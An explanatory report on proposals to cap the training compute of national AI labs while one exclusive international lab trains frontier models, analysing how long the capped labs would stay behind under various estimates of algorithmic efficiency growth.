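# Whether capped national AI labs stay behind an exclusive international lab

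## The two-tier arrangement and what staying behind means

Training a large AI model takes an enormous amount of computation, and governments can find and count the machines that do it. Several proposals for governing advanced AI rely on this. They would legally cap the computation that any company or national laboratory may use to train one model, but exempt a single laboratory run jointly by many countries. Only this joint lab could train the most powerful systems. Every other developer would become a capped lab, which could still train models below the cap.

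No government has adopted such a regime. The first detailed proposals appeared in autumn 2023, around the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit that November. They were meant to end the race between companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of work people do. They differ in membership and method, but all of them need the capped labs to stay behind for as long as the arrangement lasts, which is hard to guarantee. A cap limits only one ingredient of a model's ability. Researchers in the capped labs will keep finding better algorithms, and they may be able to copy from models the joint lab releases. Some of the joint lab's staff will leave and take what they know to other employers. Companies and governments that dislike the cap will lobby for exemptions.

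### What a cap limits

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition. Chip speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second. If each chip sustains 10^15 FLOP per second, ten thousand chips perform 10^25 FLOP in about twelve days, while a thousand chips take nearly four months. Both runs count the same under a cap on training compute. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10^21 FLOP and its GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25, ten thousand times as much.

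Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) argue in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* for limiting computing power, rather than something closer to the danger itself, because chips are physical objects, cloud providers already track the size of training runs, and every kind of AI needs computing whatever its design. Algorithms and data offer no comparable way to enforce a limit. Belfield adds that a regulator can know the size of a run before it starts, whereas developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, and sometimes only after releasing it.

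Compute is still only a proxy. How much capability a lab gets from a given amount of compute is its algorithmic efficiency, and this rises as people find better model designs, better training recipes and better data. Multiplying the two gives effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Effective compute is the compute used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, with efficiency set at 1 on the day the cap takes effect. If a lab later trains a model with 10^25 FLOP using methods three times as efficient, its effective compute is 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model is about as good as one trained with that much compute on day one. The lab has broken no rule, because the law limits only the compute used. Hausenloy and colleagues concede this, calling a compute cap effective in the short term, until gains in efficiency force an adjustment.

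Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, also affects the second factor. In the simplest version, a developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce them. The developer's efficiency jumps, but the gain comes from the stronger lab's compute and owes little to any new idea of the developer's. A joint lab that sells access to its models could therefore be contributing to its rivals' progress.

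### MAGIC, Intelsat for AGI and the "CERN for AI"

Hausenloy and colleagues go furthest, proposing a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) that would be the only body in the world permitted to train models above a compute threshold. Its member states would impose a moratorium on everyone else, require cloud providers to block training runs above the threshold, and check one another's enforcement. To make the ban last, they would also have to track and control specialised chips. Work on narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, would continue as before.

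One of the three, Andrea Miotti, set out rules for the labs below MAGIC. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) sets two thresholds. Only MAGIC may train above the upper one, the moratorium threshold. Between the two, a company may train if it gives a regulator positive evidence that its system is safe. Below the lower one, MAGIC leaves developers alone. A capped lab in this scheme may therefore still face a good deal of regulation, and it can never cross the upper threshold. Miotti also wrote a draft treaty for the moratorium, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023).

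The second design takes its name from Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly owned a satellite network from the 1960s. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is a research note by the philosopher William MacAskill, who presents it as work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong. His "Intelsat for AGI" would begin with a small group made up of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries such as the Netherlands and Japan that are essential to making chips. China could join later. The group would hire one or more existing companies to develop AGI, and its members would ban frontier training outside the project. Countries that stay out but respect the limit on training would get a share of the profits and restricted access to the project's models. Those that break it would lose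 all AI-related trade.

In the summary of MacAskill's plan this is a flat ban, but his draft treaty text is looser. A member may train above the threshold if the project approves and if inspectors can verify that the new model will not be able to "meaningfully automate AI R&D", that is, do a substantial part of the work of AI research. The treaty therefore gives the project a monopoly on that one capability and lets members seek permits for other training above the threshold, while MAGIC's upper tier allows no such exceptions.

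People use the phrase "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory, for quite different things. Miotti uses it for MAGIC. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, means a civilian project that pools the resources of many countries and companies. *CERN for AI*, a proposal from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) in Brussels, describes a European laboratory that would help Europe catch up with the United States and China, which is close to the opposite of an exclusive world project. The version that matters here comes from *Plan A*, a 2026 post by AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The post lists plans that the group would like to see worked out in detail. In one of them, countries build the most advanced models together while every other developer is "regulated to be substantially behind in capabilities". The entry contains little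 more than that, and does not specify how far behind counts as substantial or whether the regulation would apply to compute, algorithms or something else.

The two-tier arrangement is also an alternative to what the AI Futures Project itself recommends. In the group's scenario, *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. The agreement behind that delay does not depend on an exclusive lab. Several companies in several countries would reach comparable levels under it, as the project's Daniel Kokotajlo explains in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

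### What exclusivity is for

The main thing a monopoly buys is time. MacAskill wants "breathing space" during what he calls an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up sharply. Even the ability to pause for a few months at a time, he writes, could be hugely valuable. He lists other gains: the project could put harmless uses first, ban certain dangerous ones, and protect its model weights more easily. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run and alter it.)

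Hausenloy and colleagues instead want time to make models provably safe. MAGIC would first look for provably safe designs that match the best existing models, which in 2023 meant GPT-4. It would build more capable models only after succeeding at that, and if it could not show safety, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. They admit that the safer designs would probably be weaker than conventional models trained on the same compute, a "safety tax" that would make them lose in open competition. Exclusivity would protect the lab from that competition while it deliberately moves slowly.

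The two designs require the capped labs to stay behind for different lengths of time. MacAskill asks for "at least a short-term monopoly", and his treaty is an interim one that members would replace within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. MAGIC has no end date. Its monopoly would have to last until someone solves the safety problem, and nobody can say when that will be. A gap that lasts three years could therefore be enough for MacAskill's design but not for MAGIC.

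One objection to exempting the joint lab from the cap is that if a training run above the cap is dangerous, it is dangerous whoever carries it out. This is a serious worry about MAGIC, and its proposers' best reply is the promise to stop and wait. If such a run is safe, governments will want to do it too, which could make the two tiers unstable. Each time the joint lab trains safely above the cap, the capped labs gain an argument for raising it.

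### Behind the joint lab, or below a dangerous level

"Staying behind" can mean two different goals. One is a relative gap, where the capped labs stay well below the joint lab. The other is an absolute ceiling, where no capped lab reaches some dangerous level of ability, however capable the joint lab is. The AI Futures Project's "substantially behind" is only a relative gap. Miotti's moratorium threshold is meant to be a ceiling, since its purpose is to prevent anyone outside MAGIC from building AGI. (He writes that a threshold set "too low" would let outsiders build it, but the logic requires "too high".) MacAskill wants both. He wants his project to be "decisively ahead" of the competition, and his test for automated AI research is a ceiling for everyone outside it.

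The goals protect against different things. A relative gap lets the joint lab slow down without being overtaken. It does little to protect the public if a capped lab's model can help someone make a pathogen, because that model is just as harmful even if the joint lab has one a hundred times stronger in a secure building. A ceiling does protect against that model, but it doesn't guarantee the joint lab a lead.

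A regime can keep the capped labs far behind the joint lab and still let them reach a dangerous level. Nobody knows where that level lies, but suppose for illustration that it is an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP, and that the joint lab trains with 10^27 FLOP and the capped labs with 10^25. If algorithms then become thirty times more efficient everywhere, effective compute rises to 3 × 10^28 for the joint lab and 3 × 10^26 for the capped labs. The joint lab still has a hundred times as much, but every capped lab can now build a dangerous model.

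It is just as easy to construct the reverse failure, in which the ceiling holds but the joint lab has no lead. Suppose the joint lab behaves as MAGIC's proposers hope and spends its first years on safer designs, training nothing above 10^25 FLOP. The capped labs train at the same size, and their algorithms have hardly improved. Everyone is well under the dangerous level, but the joint lab is at best level with the capped labs, and it is behind them if its safety measures make its models less capable.

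The distinction also determines whether a threshold should rise or fall. Belfield says regulators intend to raise the thresholds that governments had begun using for extra scrutiny of large models, so that over time they catch only the few largest systems. Hausenloy and colleagues want to lower theirs. Both are responding to the same progress, but a rule meant to catch only the front-runners has to rise as their systems grow, while a rule meant to block a fixed level of danger has to fall as reaching that level takes less compute.

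### The starting case

Take a cap of 10^25 FLOP and a joint lab that trains with 10^27. The cap is half of what Belfield gives for GPT-4, and it falls between the thresholds in the proposals, 10^24 in the MAGIC papers and 10^27 in MacAskill's treaty. The joint lab has a hundredfold lead in training compute. Its lead in effective compute depends on the algorithms as well:

lead = (10^27 ÷ 10^25) × (joint lab's efficiency ÷ capped lab's efficiency)

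If the joint lab's methods are as efficient as everyone else's, its lead is a factor of 100. If it has adopted safety measures that make its methods a tenth as efficient, the lead is a factor of 10. If it has secret methods three times as efficient as those outside, the lead is a factor of 300.

Catch-up time is how long a capped lab needs to reach the joint lab's current level. For illustration, if the capped labs' efficiency triples every year and they get no help from distillation, they close a hundredfold gap in a little over four years. If their efficiency rises tenfold a year, they need two years. Catch-up time is also the longest pause the joint lab can take before it loses its lead, so it is the figure to compare with MacAskill's few months and MAGIC's open-ended wait.

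There are broadly three ways to keep the tiers apart in this case. One is for the joint lab to widen its lead by training ever larger models, so that the first bracket in the formula grows faster than the capped labs improve. MacAskill leans this way and wants the project to fund much larger training runs than would otherwise happen. This can preserve a relative gap, but it does not help keep the capped labs below a fixed capability ceiling, since they improve as fast as before. It also fits poorly with the reason for having an exclusive lab, because a lab that must keep scaling to stay ahead is not free to stop.

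Governments can instead set hard limits not only on each training run but also on the chips a lab owns and the compute it uses for experiments and for running its models. These broader limits are meant to slow the capped labs' algorithmic progress as well as restrict their training. How much they would slow it depends on how much compute algorithmic research needs, which researchers dispute.

The remaining option is to keep lowering the cap. If regulators cut it exactly as fast as efficiency rises, the capped labs' maximum effective compute stays constant, which preserves the gap as long as the joint lab does not regress. If efficiency triples every year, the cap of 10^25 would fall to about 3 × 10^24 after one year and roughly 10^23 after four, and each cut would outlaw training runs that had been legal the year before.

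## How large a lead the joint lab needs

In the starting case a capped lab needs a little over four years to reach the joint lab's current level. Two quantities produce that figure. One is the joint lab's lead in training compute, R, which is 100 when it trains with 10^27 FLOP and the cap is 10^25. The other is g, the factor by which algorithmic efficiency rises in a year. On the day the cap takes effect, a capped lab has an effective compute of 10^25. After t years it has 10^25 × g^t, since its methods improve while its compute stands still, and it matches the joint lab's day-one model when g^t equals R. Solving for t gives:

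catch-up time = ln(R) ÷ ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With R = 100 and g = 3, the catch-up time is 4.61 ÷ 1.10, or 4.2 years. The 3 is a round number. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses 2.8, based on earlier measurements of language models. The table gives the catch-up time in years for other values.

| Lead in compute (R) | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 10 |
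|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 6.3 | 3.0 |

The time a lead provides grows with the logarithm of R, so at g = 3 every tenfold increase in R adds the same 2.1 years. A joint lab that goes from a hundredfold to a thousandfold lead needs ten times the compute to extend that time by half, from 4.2 to 6.3 years. The formula also applies to a lead in effective compute. If safety measures make the joint lab's methods a tenth as efficient, its hundredfold lead counts as tenfold and provides 2.1 years instead of 4.2.

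Researchers can only estimate g indirectly. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for instance, Ho, Denain and colleagues infer algorithmic progress from models' scores, training compute and release dates. g may also differ between the tiers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and several MIT colleagues suggest that much of the measured gain comes from innovations that help more at larger scale. If so, a lab stuck at 10^25 FLOP would improve more slowly than the historical average, and the 4.2 years would be too short.

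### A constant ratio and a rising level

If the joint lab keeps training at 10^27 FLOP and efficiency triples every year for everyone, R stays at 100 and catch-up time stays at 4.2 years. The capped labs' effective compute still grows, passing 10^26 FLOP after 2.1 years, 10^27 after 4.2 and 10^28 after 6.3. They reach any given level of effective compute 4.2 years after the joint lab does.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of rising efficiency. They adapted the pair from Tucker and colleagues, who applied it to data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). The access effect is that training a model to a given standard costs less, so more developers can afford it. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.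 The performance effect is that every developer, including the richest, can train a better model than before. The biggest spender therefore stays ahead as efficiency improves and tends to reach each new capability first, including dangerous ones.

Pilz and colleagues count both cheaper chips and better algorithms, but a cap in FLOP affects the two differently. Cheaper chips cannot take a capped lab past 10^25 FLOP, but they let more labs afford that much, so the number of developers training right at the cap should grow over the years. A joint lab that finds a dangerous capability in its own model therefore has about four years before a growing number of other labs can reproduce it. Pilz and colleagues want governments to use that time by requiring large developers to test for such capabilities and share what they find.

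### What a pause costs

If the joint lab pauses, its best model stays at an effective compute of 10^27 while the capped labs keep tripling theirs every year. The hundredfold lead shrinks to 76-fold after three months, 33-fold after one year and 11-fold after two years. Each month of pause shortens the time the capped labs need to catch up by one month.

Under the MAGIC proposal, the joint lab would wait for a breakthrough in safety, however long that takes. By the formula, the capped labs would catch up in 4.2 years, which is awkward for an arrangement whose main purpose is to let the joint lab stop.

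The joint lab can recover some of the lead it loses during a pause. The ratio between the two legal run sizes stays the same, so if its methods are as good as everyone else's when it resumes, it can train one new model with 10^27 FLOP and be a hundredfold ahead again. To keep its methods current, it has to know what the capped labs learned during the pause, which it can read in their papers if they publish. Otherwise, it needs to have continued its own algorithmic research, which a strict pause might forbid.

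If the joint lab finds something alarming in its first 10^27 model and halts, the capped labs will still build a model of that level 4.2 years after the joint lab did, and their model will have the same problem. Safety researchers have those 4.2 years to solve it, unless regulators lower the cap as efficiency rises.

MacAskill asks for a much smaller lead than MAGIC's proposers do. In the Forethought note, he wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. At g = 3, that is a lead of 1.0 to 2.1 years, easily enough for a pause of a few months. But a project that pauses for three months every year, and never makes up the lost time, would use up a threefold lead in four years and a tenfold lead in a little over eight. His treaty could run for up to five years after AGI, so a threefold lead might not be enough.

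MacAskill's multiples compare the project's training compute with that of the largest run companies would have carried out without it, whereas R compares it with the cap. His treaty sets the cap at 10^27 FLOP and allows it to change. If the largest run would otherwise have been 10^27 FLOP, the project trains with 3 × 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP, and R is 3 to 10. If it would have been 10^28, the project trains with 3 × 10^28 to 10^29, R is 30 to 100, and catch-up time is 3.1 to 4.2 years. Capping companies at a tenth of the compute they would have used adds as much to the lead as giving the project ten times as much compute, at no expense to the project. The extra compute could be very expensive. MacAskill expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade on current trends, and thinks governments might find it politically hard to put even that much into a single project, let alone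 $10 trillion.

All of this treats the capped labs' progress as independent of the joint lab's. The economist Li Gan drops that assumption. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival countries, a leader and a follower. The follower advances partly through its own research, at speed a, and partly through diffusion, by absorbing a share δ of its remaining gap G every month. When the leader halts, the gap shrinks at speed a + δG. As the gap narrows there is less left to absorb, and the follower has to cover the last stretch on its own research. Its catch-up time works out as:

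catch-up time = ln(1 + δG ÷ a) ÷ δ

If a follower keeps pace with the leader until the leader stops, it then needs longer to catch up than the time it was behind. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up.

However, the twelve months are an input to the model. Gan took both figures from the AI Futures Project, whose members had estimated them by judgement, and calculated the amount of diffusion that would reconcile them, which was 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. If capped labs depend on the joint lab that heavily, a pause slows them down as well, and 4.2 years understates how long the joint lab can stop. If they rely mostly on their own research and one another's, the simple formula is more accurate.

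Gan also finds that a leader will eventually lose its lead if it advances more slowly than the follower's own research, unless the leader finishes first. In Gan's example, the leader must put about 0.9 per cent of its compute into capability research to stay ahead, compared with 50 per cent at full speed. At 0.5 per cent, the follower overtakes it after about twenty months. A joint lab could therefore slow down a great deal and still stay ahead, provided most of its rivals' progress comes from diffusion.

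The timing of the leader's slowdown matters as well as its size. Gan tests a policy that caps the risk the leader may run in any month. The cap cuts the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent when there is no follower, but raises the chance that somebody causes one from 80 to 97 per cent when a follower is racing behind. This is because the cap slows the leader late, when its systems are most capable, and the follower uses the delay to catch up with less safety research behind it. These percentages depend on assumed inputs, including a follower that learns about safety at half the leader's speed, so their size means little. The direction of the effect is still a problem for MacAskill, who wants the lead so that the project can go slowly at crucial points.

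The time a follower needs to catch up can shrink even during a pause that everyone observes. In Gan's model, computing power keeps doubling every six months while both countries pause, so a follower that breaks the agreement later has more computing power when it does. Its catch-up time falls from twelve months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two, although the gap in capability has not changed. A cap on single training runs would not stop the capped labs from accumulating chips either.

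### Diminishing returns to a lead

A hundredfold lead in compute is not worth a fixed amount of performance. Gundlach and colleagues argue that it is worth less every year. They start from a formula for a language model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word of a text:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is effective compute in FLOP, and 1.7 is the loss that remains however much compute is used. The exponent is small, so returns diminish quickly. Ten times the compute cuts the loss above 1.7 by 30 per cent, and a hundred times cuts it roughly in half. In the starting case, the formula gives a loss of 1.84 for a capped lab's first model and 1.77 for the joint lab's.

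Gundlach and colleagues then compare a company that increases its spending 3.57-fold every year with a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000 on each model. Both benefit as chips provide 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year and algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient. Cheaper chips and higher spending together increase the company's training compute fivefold a year. Including the gains from algorithms, effective compute grows by a factor of 3.9 a year for the meek developer and 14 for the company.

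At first the company pulls away. Then its loss nears the floor, where even a huge increase in compute changes little, while the meek developer's loss still has a long way to fall. The gap between them peaks and afterwards shrinks towards zero. If the weaker lab's effective compute grows by a factor of a each year and the stronger lab's by a factor of b, the peak comes after:

years to peak = ln(ln b ÷ ln a) ÷ (0.155 × ln(b ÷ a))

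For the meek developer and the company this gives 3.3 years from an equal start.

A lab with a cap in FLOP is worse off than the meek developer, because cheaper chips do not raise its limit. Its effective compute grows only 2.8-fold a year. If a joint lab starts level with it and expands its training compute fivefold a year, ln b is 2.64 and ln a is 1.03. Their ratio is 2.56, the logarithm of that is 0.94, and dividing by 0.155 × 1.61 shows that the gap peaks after 3.8 years. Losing the benefit of cheaper chips delays the peak by only about five months, but makes the gap at the peak some 40 per cent larger.

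With these growth rates, the gap in loss is widest when the joint lab's lead in compute reaches about 430-fold, whatever the cap is. In the starting case the joint lab begins a hundredfold ahead, and if it grows fivefold a year it reaches that point in eleven months. After ten years, the gap in loss has fallen to 38 per cent of its starting size, but a capped lab would then need twenty years to match the joint lab's latest model. If the joint lab instead stays at 10^27 FLOP, the gap in loss shrinks by about 15 per cent a year from the first day, while the joint lab's lead in years does not change.

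The timing of the peak depends heavily on the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057 instead of 0.155, Gundlach and colleagues put their own peak at about ten years, and the version with a FLOP cap peaks slightly later. Their evidence is also thin on training compute, which matters most here. The best models with low running costs have closed in on the best overall, but that comparison doesn't cover training. For training, they had to use the number of parameters as a rough proxy for compute, and by that measure the gap looks constant or growing. They call the data inconclusive.

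They also doubt whether the formula applies to newer methods. It describes models that learn to predict human text, which involves a limited number of abilities. Reinforcement learning and machine-generated training data can teach a model things that no human text contains, so the floor may mean much less for models trained with them.

### Bounded and unbounded measures

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, revisits the shrinking gap and finds that it depends almost entirely on the choice of loss as the measure of performance. The paper proves that if a measure has an upper limit, the gap between leader and follower eventually closes, provided both labs' effective compute keeps growing exponentially. If the measure has no limit, the gap closes only when the measure grows more slowly than log log C, where C is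 effective compute.

The double logarithm comes from exponential growth in compute, which makes log C rise linearly over time. With the growth rates above, log C rises 2.56 times as fast for the joint lab as for the capped lab, so in the long run it is about 2.56 times as large. Taking a second logarithm turns that constant ratio into a constant difference, so on a measure that grows like log log C, the gap between the labs approaches a constant. Log log C grows extremely slowly, from 4.05 at 10^25 FLOP to 4.13 at 10^27 FLOP. Many unbounded measures that people care about grow faster than that, and on those the leader stays ahead permanently.

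The theorem assumes that the leader's compute keeps growing faster than the follower's. A joint lab that stays at 10^27 FLOP is in a weaker position, because the ratio of its compute to the follower's is constant. Among measures that grow smoothly, the gap then closes on any that grow more slowly than log C, rather than only on those that grow more slowly than log log C.

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two software engineers who use the same coding agents. One checks the agent's work at regular intervals and wants it to be right as often as possible within each interval. The success rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, so in time this engineer will hardly notice whether the agent came from a leading lab or a much poorer one. The other wants to hand over the longest task the agent can finish with a tolerable error rate. Task length has no upper limit, so a bigger model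 is always worth having.

One idealised model that Fogelson and colleagues discuss treats a task as a chain of independent steps, each with the same small chance of error. They estimate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times the compute, so a hundredfold compute lead roughly halves the number of errors. If the capped lab's model gets 1 per cent of steps wrong, the joint lab's gets about 0.5 per cent. If efficiency then rises 2.8-fold a year for 8.7 years with compute unchanged, both error rates fall to a quarter of those levels.

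| | Capped lab | Joint lab | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a ten-step task, at the start | 90.4% | 95.1% | 4.7 points |
| Success on a ten-step task, 8.7 years later | 97.5% | 98.8% | 1.2 points |
| Longest task with even odds of success, at the start | 69 steps | 138 steps | 69 steps |
| Longest task with even odds of success, 8.7 years later | 277 steps | 554 steps | 277 steps |

The same two models have nearly converged by one measure and moved four times further apart by the other. Real tasks are more complicated because an agent can notice a mistake and go back, but the pattern does not depend on the particular numbers. The longest task is close to what the evaluator METR calls a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats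 the time horizon as a function of effective training compute.

### Which measure matters for danger

Some harms require only that a model reach a fixed level of capability. Fogelson and colleagues give the examples of reproducing a software vulnerability, automating a phishing campaign or guiding a novice through key steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. A model that does these things reliably is dangerous however much better the joint lab's model is. Success at these tasks has an upper limit, so the capped labs' models eventually do them reliably too. For these harms, R only affects when that happens. The capped labs reach the required level in 2.1 years if it takes an effective compute of 10^26, and in 6.3 years if it takes 10^28. Compute controls then "function as a delay rather than a permanent ceiling", as Fogelson and colleagues write of export controls.

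The delay can still be valuable. Gundlach and colleagues call it a "governance window", in which a trusted organisation can get used to powerful models and work out safety procedures before everybody has those models. They add that the same window lets a small group accumulate power.

Other harms depend on how an attacker compares with a defender, for example in how many targets it can hit, how fast it exploits a weakness, or how well it adapts when someone fights back. A lasting lead is useful against these harms. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the leading developer could use its stronger models to find vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them, among other defensive uses. In a contest where only rank counts, even a small lead on a bounded measure may be decisive, because a tiny edge can win every time. Fogelson and colleagues say their framework does not cover such contests.

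The joint lab's lead protects people far better against a capped lab's cyberattack than against its pathogen. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may favour the attacker, and that even a very capable protein-prediction model might not easily find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a somewhat weaker model.

Once a capped lab's models can do a substantial part of AI research, the lab will improve faster. This changes g, so a catch-up time calculated with g = 3 no longer applies. MacAskill's treaty is meant to keep the ability to do AI research inside the project. As an example of what an intelligence explosion might bring, he mentions a gain in algorithmic efficiency of five orders of magnitude within a year. If the capped labs shared in a gain of that size, a hundredfold lead would last less than five months and a tenfold lead about ten weeks.

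## Better algorithms under a fixed cap

The catch-up time of 4.2 years in the starting case assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Published estimates range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. The joint lab's hundredfold lead would last about ten years at the lowest rate and a little over one year at the highest. The estimates differ partly because the data are poor and partly because they measure different things, and only some of them describe a lab working under a cap.

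### What improves

Algorithmic progress covers several kinds of work. Researchers change a model's architecture, the layout of its network. The largest change began in 2017, when developers started to replace the LSTM, which reads text one word at a time, with the Transformer, which relates all the words of a passage to one another at once. Researchers also improve the training recipe, such as the procedure that adjusts the weights or how a developer divides compute between a bigger model and more text. They find, filter and increasingly generate better data. After the main training run, called pre-training, they add post-training, in which a model might practise solving problems and receive a reward for each success.

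In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho prefers the term "software progress" to "algorithmic progress" because he suspects that most of the efficiency gains come from better data.

Some experimental evidence supports him. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published model recipe and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and gave the models ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text helped as much as using 12 times the compute, and switching recipes helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute. Together, the newest text and recipe gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year. That is the lowest of the published rates, and Patel and Han warn against reading too much into it. Their runs were a million times smaller than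 the cap in the starting case. They add that much research on models has gone into making huge runs possible, for example by keeping training stable across many thousands of chips, and small runs can't show the value of that. They also suspect that carefully filtered text matters less for a large model, which has room to learn from mediocre text too.

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, had argued for the same conclusion based on how developers work and spend money. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025. Millidge also sees signs that architectures and training procedures have begun to contribute more again.

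If data is the main source of these gains, a cap on FLOP targets the wrong input, because a capped lab can still buy or build as much data as it can afford. On the other hand, a large private collection of data is harder to copy than an idea in a published paper, so a rich joint lab could keep that part of its advantage for longer. Gains from filtering may also run out, because most of the collections that Patel and Han compared are selections from the same crawl of the web, and there is a limit to how much a developer can gain by sorting it again. Patel and Han leave open whether machine-generated text can extend the supply.

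### How fast efficiency rises

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and others, 2024) estimated the threefold rate from hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. The estimate covers pre-training only, and its 95 per cent interval, after a later update of the data, runs from 1.5 to 64. Parker Whitfill objected that the statistical model treats all labs as equally skilled at any given date, which they are not, and argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower. Ho has since called this objection potentially devastating.

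A simpler check is to compare two models trained years apart with the same compute, as a capped lab's models would be. Ho's review for Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. The newer model scores much better on a broad multiple-choice exam, which implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year. But OpenAI may have used its stronger models to help train the small one, and a capped lab might not have that help.

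The estimate of sixfold in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* takes a longer route. Ho, Denain and colleagues put 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assume that a model's place on the scale depends on two things:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much extra compute raises capability when the methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from families of models that a developer trained in different sizes with the same recipe. Only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. The average k is 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rises by 0.297 a year, so efficiency grows by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year. This result depends heavily on the Llama models used. Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold yearly gain,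 Llama 3.1 alone gives a twentyfold gain, and the full range is 1 to 50.

A hundredfold lead in compute gives the joint lab an advantage of 0.168 × ln(100), or 0.77 points on the scale, slightly more than the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3. A capped lab whose compute stays fixed gains about 0.3 points a year from better methods, so it takes 2.6 years to gain the same 0.77 points.

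*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest figures. Aaron Scher works in the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence. He set thirteen levels on an index that averages ten benchmarks, and measured how fast the smallest amount of training compute used to reach each level fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall across the levels was sixteenfold per year. The average, weighted by Scher's own judgement of which levels had the best data, was nearly sixtyfold.

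### Catching up and moving ahead

Scher notes that he measured something different from the earlier work. He measured how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability level falls once somebody has reached it. *A Rosetta Stone* and its predecessor are attempts to measure how quickly the best methods improve at the frontier.

Catching up is faster for several reasons. Followers can train on data that the leader's models produce. They know the goal is reachable and often know roughly how the leader got there. The first developer to reach a level may also have used more compute than it needed. In Scher's data, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach one of the levels, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with far less compute. As Scher points out, nobody made a tenfold algorithmic improvement in that week. Partly because of this pair, the measured rate at that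 level is an implausible 30,000-fold a year.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone*, objected that wasteful models such as Grok 3 accounted for the whole result. When Scher removed Grok 3 and the largest version of Llama 3.1, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16, and Shah withdrew the claim. Other objections still stand. Developers may have tuned recent models to the benchmarks. Many recent models also reason at length before they answer, so they do well with little training compute but cost more to run, and Scher counts only the training. By the end of the exchange, Scher expected the compute needed for a given score to fall about twentyfold in the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200, and Shah expected about thirteenfold. Shah also agreed that threefold is too low for catch-up.

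Ho's best guess, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. The table applies the catch-up formula to each rate, assuming the starting case's hundredfold lead.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Pre-training, 2019–2025, runs up to 10^19 FLOP | 1.57 | 10.2 years |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 4.2 years |
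| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training, leading models | 6 | 2.6 years |
| Ho's best guess, in the Epoch AI review | All training | 10 | 2.0 years |
| Scher, median | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 | 1.7 years |
| Scher, weighted average | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 60 | 1.1 years |

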